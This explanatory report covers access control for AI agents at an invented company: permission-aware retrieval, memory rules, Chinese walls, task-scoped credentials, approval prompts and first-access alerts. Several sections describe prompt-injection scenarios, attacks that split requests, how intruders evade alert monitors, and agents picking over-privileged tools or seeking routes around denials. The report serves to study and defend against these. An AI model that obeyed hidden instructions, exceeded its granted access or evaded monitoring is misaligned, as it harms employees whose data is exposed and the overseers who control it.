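Anthropic illustrates the choices with a fictional company, Pluto. All of Pluto's groups can read its drive and wiki through Claude. Only the engineering group can write to the ticket tracker, because its staff file tickets all day, and the person responsible for data risk approved that access.

A read-only HR connector would still let Claude open health notes for Ruth, because Claude inherits the member's permissions in the connected application. If the connector has separate tools for reading a leave balance and reading a full record, the administrator can block the full-record tool. If it has only one tool for reading records, the company has to divide the data in the HR system or build a narrower connector.

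### Copies that lose the original's permissions

Even when the data in an HR system is well divided, the system protects only the data it holds. Once someone copies a disciplinary letter into a search index, access to the copy depends on the index's permissions.

Search indexes for AI systems often store text as vectors, lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that early releases of several vector databases had no authentication. It also cites a 2023 study in which Morris and colleagues recovered most of a text from its vector. An index of disciplinary letters is therefore about as sensitive as the letters, even if it contains no readable sentences.

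Permission-aware retrieval copies documents' original permissions into the search index and checks them at each search. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* describes one version. When the service indexes a document, it stores a list of the users and groups who may read it. The service can collect this list automatically from some sources, including Microsoft's SharePoint, but the company has to supply it for others. When an employee searches, the application sends proof of the employee's identity along with its own credential. The service looks up the employee's groups and filters out every document whose list includes neither the employee nor one of those groups, so the model receives only the documents that remain.

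Forbidden passages have to be filtered out before the model reads them. If they were removed only from the assistant's answer, the model would already have read them and could repeat them in other words. *Protection Is Not One Event* concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones. It reports that enforcing permissions inside the database eliminated retrieval leaks between tenants (separate customers of a shared system).

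The copied permissions can differ from the originals. Microsoft warns of a delay before its service recognises a change, so a person whom HR has just removed from a file's list may still find the file through the index. The service supports up to 32 permission entries per file from one of Microsoft's storage systems and 1,000 from SharePoint, and may not enforce entries beyond those limits. According to Microsoft's *Use an ADLS Gen2 indexer to ingest permission metadata*, the index does not evaluate attribute-based conditions for individual documents, so it could return a file that the original storage would refuse because of such a condition.

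A service can also expose protected data when it lacks information about the user. In two 2025 preview versions of Microsoft's service, an application that sent its own valid key but no user identity could receive every document, including protected ones. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, and the service now returns only public documents in that case. If it cannot work out a user's permissions, it returns an error instead of partial results.

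Summaries are harder to protect because one paragraph can combine several sources. The cautious solution is to give a summary the strictest restriction that applies to any of its sources. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, describes how this approach can make most of a session unusable. If a session contains a harmless user preference, a private email and an untrusted web page, all of it is treated as both secret and untrusted. The proposed system instead labels each entry in the agent's memory separately.

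Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule for memory that depends on who was present. When an agent stores a fact from a conversation, it also stores the list of participants. It may use the fact later only if everyone in the new conversation was on that list:

people present now ⊆ people present when the agent recorded the fact

Suppose Ruth privately tells the assistant that the company plans to close Dana's team. The recorded audience for that fact is {Ruth}. If Ruth later asks a question in a channel with Dana, the people present are {Ruth, Dana}, so the assistant must leave the plan out of the model's input. When Ruth is alone, the assistant may use a fact from her conversation with Dana, because she already heard it. Checking the audience also helps with answers in shared channels, where the combined rule checks only the person who asks.

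If the system cannot tell who is present, Liu's rule allows only public facts. Liu tested it in 79 artificial scenarios, and no forbidden fact entered the model's input. The software therefore followed the rule in those cases, but Liu acknowledges that this result follows from the design and does not measure resistance to real attacks. The rule also withholds some harmless facts. If Ruth and Dana each tell the assistant separately about an office party, it cannot mention the party when they are together. One of the memory stores produced summaries that combined facts meant for different audiences. Liu withheld these summaries from everyone except the agent's owner because the software could not check each fact.

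However, someone who was present in the past may no longer have a right to know. Zhou and Zhang point out that a stored result can remain after the access that produced it has ended. If Ruth leaves HR, the HR system will block her new requests for pay data, but the assistant may still have an old answer in memory. The company would have to delete such memories or check them again against the source.

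Chat archives have a similar problem because anyone in a channel can read what someone else pasted there. Slack's help page *Enterprise settings & permissions* lists an option to restrict AI access to certain channels. The company could use it to exclude the HR team's channel, but the AI could still read a salary that someone had posted in the sales channel.

### Data sets that reveal more together

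An agent can sometimes work out a secret from data it is allowed to read. At the invented company, salespeople may read the sales data, which lists each person's deals, and the wiki, which says that commission is 2% of sales. If a colleague sold $1.5 million last year, the assistant can calculate that they earned $30,000 in commission without reading the pay table.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes how agents that each hold different data can together reveal sensitive information. A record that User123 bought a blood pressure monitor reveals little on its own, but it becomes sensitive if another agent can connect User123 to a name. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) defines its test cases as ones where two or more tool results together support a sensitive conclusion that no single result supports.

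A person could combine the same facts, but an agent with many connections can do so in seconds while answering an ordinary question. An attacker can also split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites an attack of this kind that succeeded in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios. It describes the general problem as unsolved, partly because nobody can specify in advance how a neural network will combine its inputs. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, also list the lack of limits on combining data among the main gaps in current systems.

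### Would a Chinese wall work for a shared agent?

Financial firms have long dealt with a narrower version of this problem. An analyst who advises one oil company should not see a competitor's confidential plans, and the industry calls the barrier that prevents this a Chinese wall. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into a formal rule under which the data a person has already accessed restricts what they can access later.

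They group all files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. A person may open a file if, for every file they have opened before, at least one of these conditions holds:

- the two files belong to the same company's dataset
- the two files belong to different conflict-of-interest classes

Suppose the system holds data on Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst may open any company's files. Once she opens a file on Oil Company A, the system refuses her access to Oil Company B, because the two oil companies are in the same class. She can still open Bank A's files, because banks are in a different class. If she had opened Oil Company B's files first, the system would have refused her access to Oil Company A.

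The rule for writing prevents an indirect leak. Suppose one analyst can read the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, and another can read those of Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's files, the second can read them. Brewer and Nash therefore let a person write to a dataset only if that person cannot read confidential data from any other company's dataset.

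In *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (1992), Sandhu objected that this makes the system almost unusable. Once an analyst has read data about two companies, even two that don't compete, such as a bank and an oil company, she cannot write anything. He proposed separating the person from the programs that run for her. She may work on the bank in one session and the oil company in another, and each session can read and write only one company's data. The system still tracks what she has read across all her sessions, so she never gets access to two competitors. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024), a later check of the 1989 model, also found that the model defined information flow loosely, and had to tighten the definitions to prove the original theorems.

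To apply the rule to the commission example, the company could move the commission terms out of the wiki and into the same conflict class as the sales data. The rule fails if it treats the assistant's service account as the person, because one user's question then restricts all 300 users. If a salesperson asks for last month's sales at 9:00 and a payroll clerk asks for the commission terms at 9:05, the system refuses the clerk because the account has already read the sales data. Under the original writing rule, the assistant also could not draft a ticket reply after reading confidential data from two sources.

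Separate agents would avoid this. Brewer and Nash prove that a company needs at least as many people as there are datasets in the largest conflict class, and the same minimum applies to agents. It is practical for a consultancy with two competing clients to give each client's team its own agent with its own memory, but a consultancy with 40 competing clients would need 40 agents.

The rule works better for a shared assistant if it applies to each human user. Brewer and Nash insist on this because a person could otherwise open both datasets by using two different programs. The company would have to record what each employee has read through every agent and every ordinary application, and pass the employee's identity with each request. Under Sandhu's approach, each conversation would also need to run separately, without memories from other people's conversations. The salesperson could then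 read the sales data but not the commission terms, while the payroll clerk could still read the terms.

But some people need both. A sales manager who checks commission payments would need an exception or a version of the data that does not identify anyone. Brewer and Nash allow free access to such sanitised data if there is enough of it that readers cannot work out where it came from. An average for a team of two would not meet that condition. If the average commission is $25,000, a member who earned $20,000 can work out that the other earned $30,000.

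The rule also covers only the conflicts that the company has listed and the access that its computers have recorded, so it cannot stop two employees from telling each other what they have read. The rule therefore makes most sense for a few known conflicts, such as rival clients. The company can protect commission terms more simply by keeping them in the HR system, where the assistant has no permission to read them.

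## What if the agent's work needs broad access?

The boundaries described so far depend on the company knowing in advance what its agent will need. Tim Rains, chief information security officer at the security company ADT, doubts that this is possible, asking in Okta's *ADT CISO Tim Rains on why AI agent access is crucial* (2026), "Can you predict what they need?"

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which stores code in repositories. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A token limited to those two would be safer, but it wouldn't be enough if the user next asked the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing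 code.

Rains wants companies to grant access just in time, require a person's approval for riskier actions, and be able to revoke access quickly. Okta, which published the interview, sells software for managing access, but the idea doesn't depend on its products. With task-scoped access, an agent can take on a wide range of tasks but has only the permissions each task needs, and only until that task ends.

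### From a request to a temporary credential

Companies usually assign employees' permissions by role because adjusting them for every task would take too much staff time. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that this reason doesn't apply to agents, whose tasks arrive as text that software can read. The process has five steps:

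1. Software outside the agent reads the user's request, preferably before the agent opens any documents that might contain hidden instructions.
2. The software derives the permissions the task needs. It can look up a known type of task or use a classifier, a model that estimates how likely the task is to need each permission.
3. It removes any permission that the agent or the user may not have, and breaks up combinations that company policy forbids, such as reading a customer database and sending email outside the company.
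4. An issuing service creates a credential for the remaining permissions, with an expiry time. GitHub already offers tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions.
5. The credential stops working when the task ends or the time runs out.

The agent needs a way to identify itself before it has any of these permissions. Surapani and colleagues recommend a separate identity credential that shows which agent is asking but does not authorise its actions.

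The combined rule for agent and person gains a third set:

allowed = permissions the task needs ∩ agent's upper limit ∩ person's permissions

Suppose Dana at the invented company asks the assistant how much leave she has left, and Ruth asks it to compare the pay of the 120 people in customer support with the pay scale in the wiki.

| | Dana's leave question | Ruth's pay audit |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Read Dana's leave balance | Read 120 pay records, read the pay scale, write one report in Ruth's folder |
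| HR items within reach | 1 of 8,000 | 120 of 8,000 |
| Approval | None | Ruth confirms the list of permissions first |
| Expiry | After the answer, or after 5 minutes | After the report, or after 2 hours |

To allow the audit, the company has to raise the agent's upper limit to include pay data, which the fixed boundary had excluded. If the software then misreads a task, the agent may receive pay data it should not have. Health notes and disciplinary letters can stay outside the limit, so the agent would not receive them even if the software misread a task.

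A hidden instruction to look up salaries would fail during Dana's task because the credential doesn't cover them. During Ruth's audit, the assistant could follow the instruction and read 120 pay records, but it would have no permission to email them. If Ruth runs four audits a year, the assistant has access to pay data for at most eight hours a year instead of 8,760. That leaves an attacker fewer opportunities, although, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, a disclosure can happen in seconds.

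### Can software work out what a task needs?

Noyan, an independent researcher, tested this with 600 written tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it required. He trained a classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. RoBERTa-large has 355 million parameters, far fewer than the models that run agents.

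He gave the riskiest permissions three points each, the middle group two and the least risky one, so granting all 15 scores 31 points. Limiting each department to the permissions its role allows removed 27.9% of those points on average, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. Few companies would give an agent every permission they have, so measuring against that baseline makes the reductions look larger. But the classifier still removed 78.3% of the points that remained after the role limits.

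These percentages count every removed permission, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, and the complete system did so in 23%. In a real company, those tasks would fail, or the agent would have to interrupt someone to ask for more access.

After seeing six examples, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks. But it granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for RoBERTa-large at the same thresholds. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that such a system should be used to block access only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a permission they needed and, on average, at least 90% of the permissions it granted were correct. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

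Many of the unnecessary grants came from permissions that were too broad. A single permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of these grants, because it covered both harmless and sensitive data. A company that limits an agent's access to what its task needs therefore still has to separate sensitive data from the rest.

Noyan also tried replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list of approved cases. This reduced the share of tasks missing a permission from 21% to 18% and improved precision. The result suggests that a company should write fixed permission sets for common requests, such as leave questions, and use a classifier only for the rest.

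The rules in step 3 that forbid certain combinations of permissions made no difference while the classifier was working. When Noyan removed the classifier to simulate an attacker bypassing it, the rules reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions in a forbidden combination. Checking what the agent does during the task could avoid blocking them, but Noyan did not test this.

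The tasks were synthetic and all legitimate, so the results don't measure how the system performs under attack. The classifier was also trained on the same six departments Noyan tested it on, so a company with different departments might get worse results.

### When the task changes along the way

A permission set derived at the start can turn out to be too small. An agent that investigates a failing build may not know until it has read the code whether it needs to change anything. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose giving the agent a small permanent set of permissions and letting it borrow others within limits set by its owner. Each loan has an expiry time and uses up part of a budget that refills gradually. In their illustration, reading costs 1 unit, writing 3 and administration 9, before a multiplier:

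cost per minute = (sum of borrowed permissions' weights) ÷ (1 − share of a forbidden combination already present)

The system forbids an agent from combining untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. Suppose an agent has read public comments, which are untrusted text. That is one of the three elements, so borrowing permission to read public code costs 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to publish changes adds a second element, which raises the price of reading and writing together to (1 + 3) ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 12 units a minute. The system always refuses permission that would add the third element. It also charges extra for requests repeated in quick succession.

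In a simulation of the build repair, borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240 units of the budget. The agent instead read first and requested write access only after finding the fault, so it used 93 units and held write access for six minutes. In a simulated attack, a hidden instruction made an agent borrow access to eight private repositories before the budget stopped it from opening a ninth. When it tried to publish the code, the rule on forbidden combinations blocked it.

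The rule applies even after the agent has given up a permission, because what it read remains in the conversation. If the assistant has also read a customer's email in the session it used for Ruth's audit, it is not allowed to send anything outside the company. The rule would block some legitimate work, such as sending an approved summary to an outside auditor, unless the owner made an exception.

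This is a proposal, and Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate it. The limits would hold whatever the agent did, as long as every route to the data went through the issuing service. But the prices would reduce the number of permissions used only if the agent took them into account.

### Does the agent choose the narrower tool?

An agent may have several tools that could complete the same task. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a calendar. One tool reads only the calendar, while another searches the whole workspace, including emails and files. Both can find the answer, but the second gives the agent access to far more data.

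The researchers built 544 simulated scenarios, each with six tools, three of which had higher privileges. They checked that each tool could complete the task alone. The narrower tools sometimes returned temporary faults, such as a connection error. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the narrower ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5. Models did this more often after errors. GPT-5.2 started with a more powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but moved to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrower tool and in 35 after trying two.

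*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. In one scenario, the agent had to record a new manager for an employee. Three tools used the normal HR process, with its checks and notifications. The others bypassed it, for example by writing directly to the employee database. The first call to each normal tool failed, but a second call to the same tool succeeded.

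The researchers added a note to each tool description with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. Separately, they tested an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and retry at the same level after an error. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, showed the biggest fall from the notes alone:

| What Qwen3.5-397B received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
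|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes about privilege halved early use of powerful tools, but mostly because the agent tried all three normal tools before turning to a powerful one. When it had both the notes and the instruction, it more often retried the failed call and finished the job. Notes of the same length about response times did not reduce early use for any model, so the effect came from the information about privilege.

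Results for individual models depend heavily on the setup. Yang and colleagues measured 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while the second team measured 12.9%. Still, both experiments show that an agent may use a powerful tool just because it has one. A company can easily add notes and instructions, but it can rule out the direct database edit only by leaving that permission out of the task's credential.

### Refused work, delays and misread tasks

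Denying an agent a permission it needs gives an attacker no extra access, but it stops legitimate work. The agent may also look for a way around the refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, reports that agents by design try other routes after someone denies a request.

Deriving permissions also takes time. Noyan cites published benchmarks in which Claude Haiku 4.5 takes 0.6 to 1.0 seconds to start responding, while models like RoBERTa-large take tens to several hundred milliseconds. He did not time either in his own experiment. A one-second delay hardly matters for a pay audit, but Ruth could take all afternoon to approve the permissions if she is in meetings.

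Expiry times are also hard to set. Surapani and colleagues note that a credential can expire partway through a task or stay valid after it ends. Frequent renewals protect against credentials outlasting the task, but they encourage people to grant broad, lasting approval.

Some requests don't contain enough information to derive the right permissions. For example, "Summarize and send the report" doesn't name a recipient. The software could ask for one, or it could allow sending only to the person who made the request. Manipulated requests are more dangerous. If an attacker can add "and include everyone's salary" to the description of Dana's task, the classifier may grant pay access because the task now appears to need it. The combined rule would still protect her colleagues' pay, but not if the attacker made the same addition to one of Ruth's tasks.

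### Approval prompts that people stop reading

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends temporary access to sensitive systems, with human approval where appropriate. Approval lets a person check what the software might have misread, but only if that person reads the request before approving it.

According to the paper on elastic least privilege, Anthropic has found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

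Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping checks under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect tiredness rather than trust. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users switched on automatic approval more often and also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have been supervising the work by interrupting the agent instead of approving each action.

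Prompts can also fail to show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105. Automatic approval contributed to 80 and uninformative prompts to 31. For instance, a prompt might show a short command that runs a script without showing what the script does to the user's files. These are all reports of problems, so they can't show how often approval works.

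One remedy is to ask the user for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act without asking inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, cut prompts by 84%. It also describes products that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to check actions, and the company says research by its own staff and outside groups suggests that this is safer than how people typically handle prompts. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, since fewer interruptions make its product more attractive.

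Where approval is still needed, Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the action, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request, with options to narrow the request or approve it once. Ruth's prompt could read: "Read the pay records of 120 customer support employees for your pay audit, for up to two hours." She is already allowed to read these records, so the prompt mainly lets her check that the assistant has understood what she asked for. If it listed all 2,000 employees, she could narrow the request. Dana's leave question should produce no prompt, because the credential covers only one figure that she is already allowed to see.

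### How to judge a system that grants access by task

The share of attacks a system stops is a poor measure by itself, because a system that refuses every request prevents every attack that needs access. Surapani and colleagues also want evaluations to report false denials, the burden on users, delay, compatibility with existing identity systems and whether the audit trail remains intact. For systems that adjust permissions based on risk, they add the effort of writing policies and resistance to attackers who change their methods. Tests with hidden instructions should also record what the agent could have done after obeying one, since reading a wiki page is much less serious than sending out payroll data.

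The tool-choice experiment shows why evaluations should count completed tasks. When the researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B the privilege notes, its early use of powerful tools fell from 12.9% to 3.9%, but its task completion rate also fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, partly because it often called tools that did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose a powerful tool too early, but without notes or an instruction it completed only 19.9% of tasks because it usually stopped and reported the errors instead of trying again.

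User burden includes the number of prompts, the time people spend on them and the quality of their decisions. Parkinson and colleagues, who propose temporary loans of access, suggest mixing in malicious requests and measuring how often people approve them. The invented company could test this by occasionally adding health notes to the permission list for a pay audit and seeing whether Ruth notices.

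## How does a first-access alert work, and how often is it wrong?

Suppose Ruth approves an agent's permissions for a pay audit without noticing that they include health notes. The HR system will then release the notes if the agent requests them. A first-access alert could still flag the mistake, because the agent's account has never opened health notes before. Companies used these alerts on employees' accounts for years before they had agents, and nearly all measurements of the alerts come from people, whose habits may differ from an agent's.

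### The basic rule

For each account, monitoring software keeps a set of the resources the account has used within a fixed period, called the window. It raises an alert when the account uses something outside that set:

alert if resource ∉ {resources the account used in the last W days}

Here W is the length of the window and ∉ means "is not in". The software works through the access log one entry at a time:

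1. It reads which account used which resource, and when.
2. It removes from the account's set any resource the account last used more than W days ago.
3. If the resource is still in the set, the software updates the date of last use and does nothing else.
4. If the resource is not in the set, the software adds it. During an initial learning period it does this silently, and afterwards it also raises an alert.

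Suppose the software looks back 90 days, and in that time Dana has used only the tickets, the wiki and the chat archive. On Monday she opens the refund database, and the software raises an alert. On Tuesday she opens it again and there is no alert, because the database is now in the set of systems she has used.

Bowman, Laprade and colleagues tested a rule like this in *Detecting Lateral Movement in Enterprise Computer Networks with Unsupervised Graph AI*. After the first alert for a new login, the rule added that login to the known ones. This avoids repeated alerts for the same login, but security staff get only one warning. If a thief is using Dana's password and an analyst dismisses Monday's alert, the thief can keep using the refund database without raising another.

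The rule's main advantage is that anyone can understand its alerts. *Behavior analytics system for determining the cybersecurity risk*, a patent from Exabeam, which sells monitoring software, gives this as the reason commercial products use such rules so widely. The rule also needs no examples of past attacks, which few companies have.

### Choosing the window, the learning period and the grain

The window should be long enough to cover work that people do only occasionally. If Ruth checks the pay data every quarter, a 30-day window would raise an alert each time, while a 180-day window would raise one only the first time. But a long window also treats old access as normal. If Dana helped in payroll for a month last year and nobody removed her permission, a thief who opened the payroll system with her password would trigger no alert under a two-year window.

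Without a learning period, a new employee would trigger an alert for every system they opened on their first morning. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on investigating incidents with its security product Sentinel tells customers to start looking for results about one week after switching on behaviour analysis. A week is long enough to learn someone's daily habits but not their month-end tasks. Bowman and colleagues used 40 days of logins. A longer learning period reduces false positives later, but whatever an account does during that time becomes part of its baseline without anyone checking it, including anything done by someone who has already stolen the password.

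The company also has to decide what counts as one resource, and a hospital study shows how much this matters. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) examined one week of access logs from the University of Michigan Health System, in which about 12,000 users opened the records of 124,000 patients. There were roughly 500,000 distinct user-patient pairs, or about 42 patients per user.

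If a hospital's whole record system counts as one resource, hardly any employees will raise an alert, and a nurse who looks up a celebrity will go unnoticed because she uses the system every day. In 2008, hospital employees opened Britney Spears's medical records without a proper reason. If each patient's record counts as a separate resource, the software can flag the nurse, but it will also flag her colleagues whenever they treat someone new.

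A company can choose something in between, such as treating leave balances, pay data and health notes as three resources. This works only if the HR system logs them separately and someone has labelled them by sensitivity. Even then, the alert would not fire if Ruth read a neighbour's health note out of curiosity, because she regularly opens health notes for her job.

### Why most first accesses are legitimate

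People's work changes all the time, and these changes can trigger false alerts. *First-time Access to an Asset* (Lin, 2017) gives the examples of an employee who moves to a project with a different application and one who opens a database server that has replaced an old one. Lin, Exabeam's chief data scientist, calls the large number of false positives an "open secret" among people who work with these alerts. The admission is candid, since Exabeam sells such alerts, but it also introduces the company's remedy.

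Independent figures come from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation* (Sanna Passino, Turcotte and Heard, 2020) compares 56 days of logins by about 12,000 users with the 25 days that followed. In the later period, 11,418 of the 76,240 pairs of user and destination computer were new (15%), or about one per user and more than 450 a day across the laboratory. Among pairs of user and the computer they logged in from, 24% were new.

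The laboratory's security team staged a mock attack during the later period, so some of the new pairs were hostile. But the researchers say that new connections are normal and would produce many more alerts each day than staff could act on. About 30% of the new destination pairs involved a user or computer that had not appeared in the first 56 days. A longer window would not have prevented those alerts, because there was no earlier history to include.

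*Modelling new edge formation in a computer network through Bayesian variable selection* (Metelli and Heard, 2014) found that uninfected computers regularly form new connections, often in bursts. *New edge activity and anomaly detection in a large computer network* (Metelli) reports that the rate of new connections differs greatly between machines, so what is normal for one may be very unusual for another. For example, an IT administrator might open ten unfamiliar servers in a day, while an accountant might open none for months.

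One response is to give each account or computer its own expected rate. *Using new edges for anomaly detection in computer networks*, a patent, describes software that learns how often each machine forms new connections and flags a machine only when its rate within a time window differs enough from that baseline. This would not flag the administrator on an ordinary day. The method is suited to detecting an intruder who explores many machines, but it may miss an employee who opens one disciplinary letter, because a single new access may not exceed the expected rate.

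### How the plain rule performed in a real network

Bowman and colleagues tested the plain rule on a different set of Los Alamos data, in which logins from a staged attack are labeled. The software learned from 40 days without reported attacks, and they then tested it on 18 days that contained 749 attack logins. It caught 542 of them (72%) but also flagged 530,082 legitimate logins, nearly 30,000 a day.

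The paper gives the false positive rate as 4.4%, which sounds tolerable. But that is the share of legitimate logins that raised an alert. A security analyst needs to know how many of the alerts are genuine, which is called precision:

precision = harmful accesses flagged ÷ all accesses flagged

In this test, 542 alerts were for attack logins and 530,082 were false alarms, so about 0.1% of alerts were correct. An analyst would have had to open nearly 1,000 alerts, on average, to find one attack login. The total number of alerts is much higher than the number of new pairs that Sanna Passino and colleagues counted, partly because Bowman and colleagues also included machine accounts.

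The rule missed 207 attack logins. Given how the rule works, each must have either already appeared in the record or repeated a login the rule had just flagged. The repeats matter less, because staff would already have had a warning.

On a simulated network with six computers, the same rule caught all 129 attack logins and raised only 11 false alarms. The researchers warn that this is likely only in small, simulated networks, where the attacker has to use machines that nobody in the victim's position has used before. A sales demonstration on a small test network could mislead for the same reason.

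### Predicting an access from what colleagues do

Dana's first visit to the refund database is not surprising if most of her colleagues in support already use it, but her first visit to the pay system is surprising if none of them has ever opened it. Exabeam built its remedy on this idea, which Lin compares to recommending films. A streaming service can use the ratings of people with similar tastes to guess whether someone will like a film they have not seen. Similarly, software can use the access patterns of similar employees to estimate how likely an employee is to use a system.

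Dana belongs to a department, an office and several permission groups, which overlap, so it is not obvious which colleagues to compare her with. *Sharpening First-Time Access Alerts for Insider Threat Detection* (Lin, 2022) describes research that Exabeam presented at a workshop in 2017. It reports that combining department and Windows security group gave better predictions than using the security group alone or no group information.

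The data is also mostly blank. Lin's 2017 article describes a medium-sized company with 10,000 users and 40,000 systems, which makes 400 million possible pairs. Most users have opened only a handful of systems. Exabeam therefore uses a factorization machine, a formula that can estimate the value of a pair that has never occurred:

y = w₀ + Σ wᵢ·xᵢ + Σ(i<j) ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩·xᵢ·xⱼ

The symbols mean:

- y is the score for the access, and a higher score means that the access was more to be expected
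- xᵢ is one fact about the access, such as 1 if the user works in support and 0 if not
- w₀ is a starting value that is the same for every access
- wᵢ is the weight of fact i on its own
- vᵢ is a list of k numbers that the software learns for fact i
- ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is the dot product of two such lists, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results
- Σ means "add up", and i<j means that each pair of facts counts once

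Suppose three facts are true of Dana's access: the user is Dana, her department is support, and the resource is the refund database. With k = 2, the software might have learned the list (0.9, 0.2) for support and (1.0, 0.3) for the refund database. Their dot product is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.96, a high value. For the pay system it might have learned (−0.6, 0.9), and the dot product with support is then −0.36. With invented values for the other parts, the scores come out like this:

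| Part of the formula | Refund database | Pay system |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Weights of the single facts | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Dana combined with support | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Dana combined with the resource | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Support combined with the resource | 0.96 | −0.36 |
| Score y | 1.79 | 0.01 |

The software learns the refund database's list of numbers from everyone who has used it, and Dana's list from everything else she has used. It can then multiply the two lists. It could not learn a separate weight for "Dana and the refund database", because she had never used that database.

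If the score is above a threshold, the software treats the alert as a false positive and ignores it. Otherwise, the access adds points to a separate risk score for the user's session. The patent also describes a version in which the first score only changes how many points the access adds, so no alert is ignored completely.

### Training on accesses that never happened

To learn the numbers, the software needs examples of both ordinary and improper accesses. A company's logs contain plenty of ordinary accesses but hardly any confirmed as improper. *A Graph-based Framework for Reducing False Positives in Authentication Alerts* (Wang, Hallgren and Larson, 2024) describes confirmed malicious logins as extremely scarce in industry.

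Exabeam's software invents examples of improper access. It finds systems that at least one person in HR has used and nobody in engineering has, then pairs engineers with those systems at random. It does the same with HR staff and systems that only engineers use. In one version, the invented pairs have a target score of 0, real pairs with one access in thirty days have a target of 1, and real pairs with two or more have a target of 2. The software adjusts its numbers until the formula comes close to these targets on 80% of the data, and uses the other 20% to choose settings such as k.

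Some of the made-up examples will be wrong. An engineer who has never opened the HR system may lack permission, or she may not need it until she has to connect it to a new office assistant. Lin acknowledges this and says Exabeam labels only a carefully chosen sample of the missing pairs as improper. If it labelled all of them, the software would learn to treat every first access as improper.

### What Exabeam's test found

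Exabeam tested the method on first-access alerts for four kinds of resource. For three of them, it could suppress close to half of the alerts caused by legitimate access while still flagging nearly all of those caused by malicious access. The three kinds were machines people reached through two Windows login methods, machines they used for shared files or printing, and network zones.

For the fourth kind, programs running on employees' computers, suppressing half of the alerts about legitimate activity reduced detection of malicious cases to about 90%. Lin suggests this is because attackers often run the same programs as everyone else.

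However, none of the malicious cases was real. The researchers assumed that every first access in the logs was legitimate, and created the malicious ones by pairing users with resources they had not used. Lin's example of a rule for choosing these pairs is that none of the user's peers had used the resource either. A method based on peers should find such cases the easiest to detect, and they resemble the invented pairs in its training data. "Nearly all" therefore refers to intruders who open resources that their victim's peers don't use.

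If a more careful thief steals Dana's password and opens the refund database, the score of 1.79 will suppress the alert because her colleagues use that database too. The alert will also be suppressed if Dana herself opens it to steal customers' card details. Peer prediction reduces alerts by assuming that what is normal for a group is probably harmless for each member, and the test did not include cases where that assumption is false.

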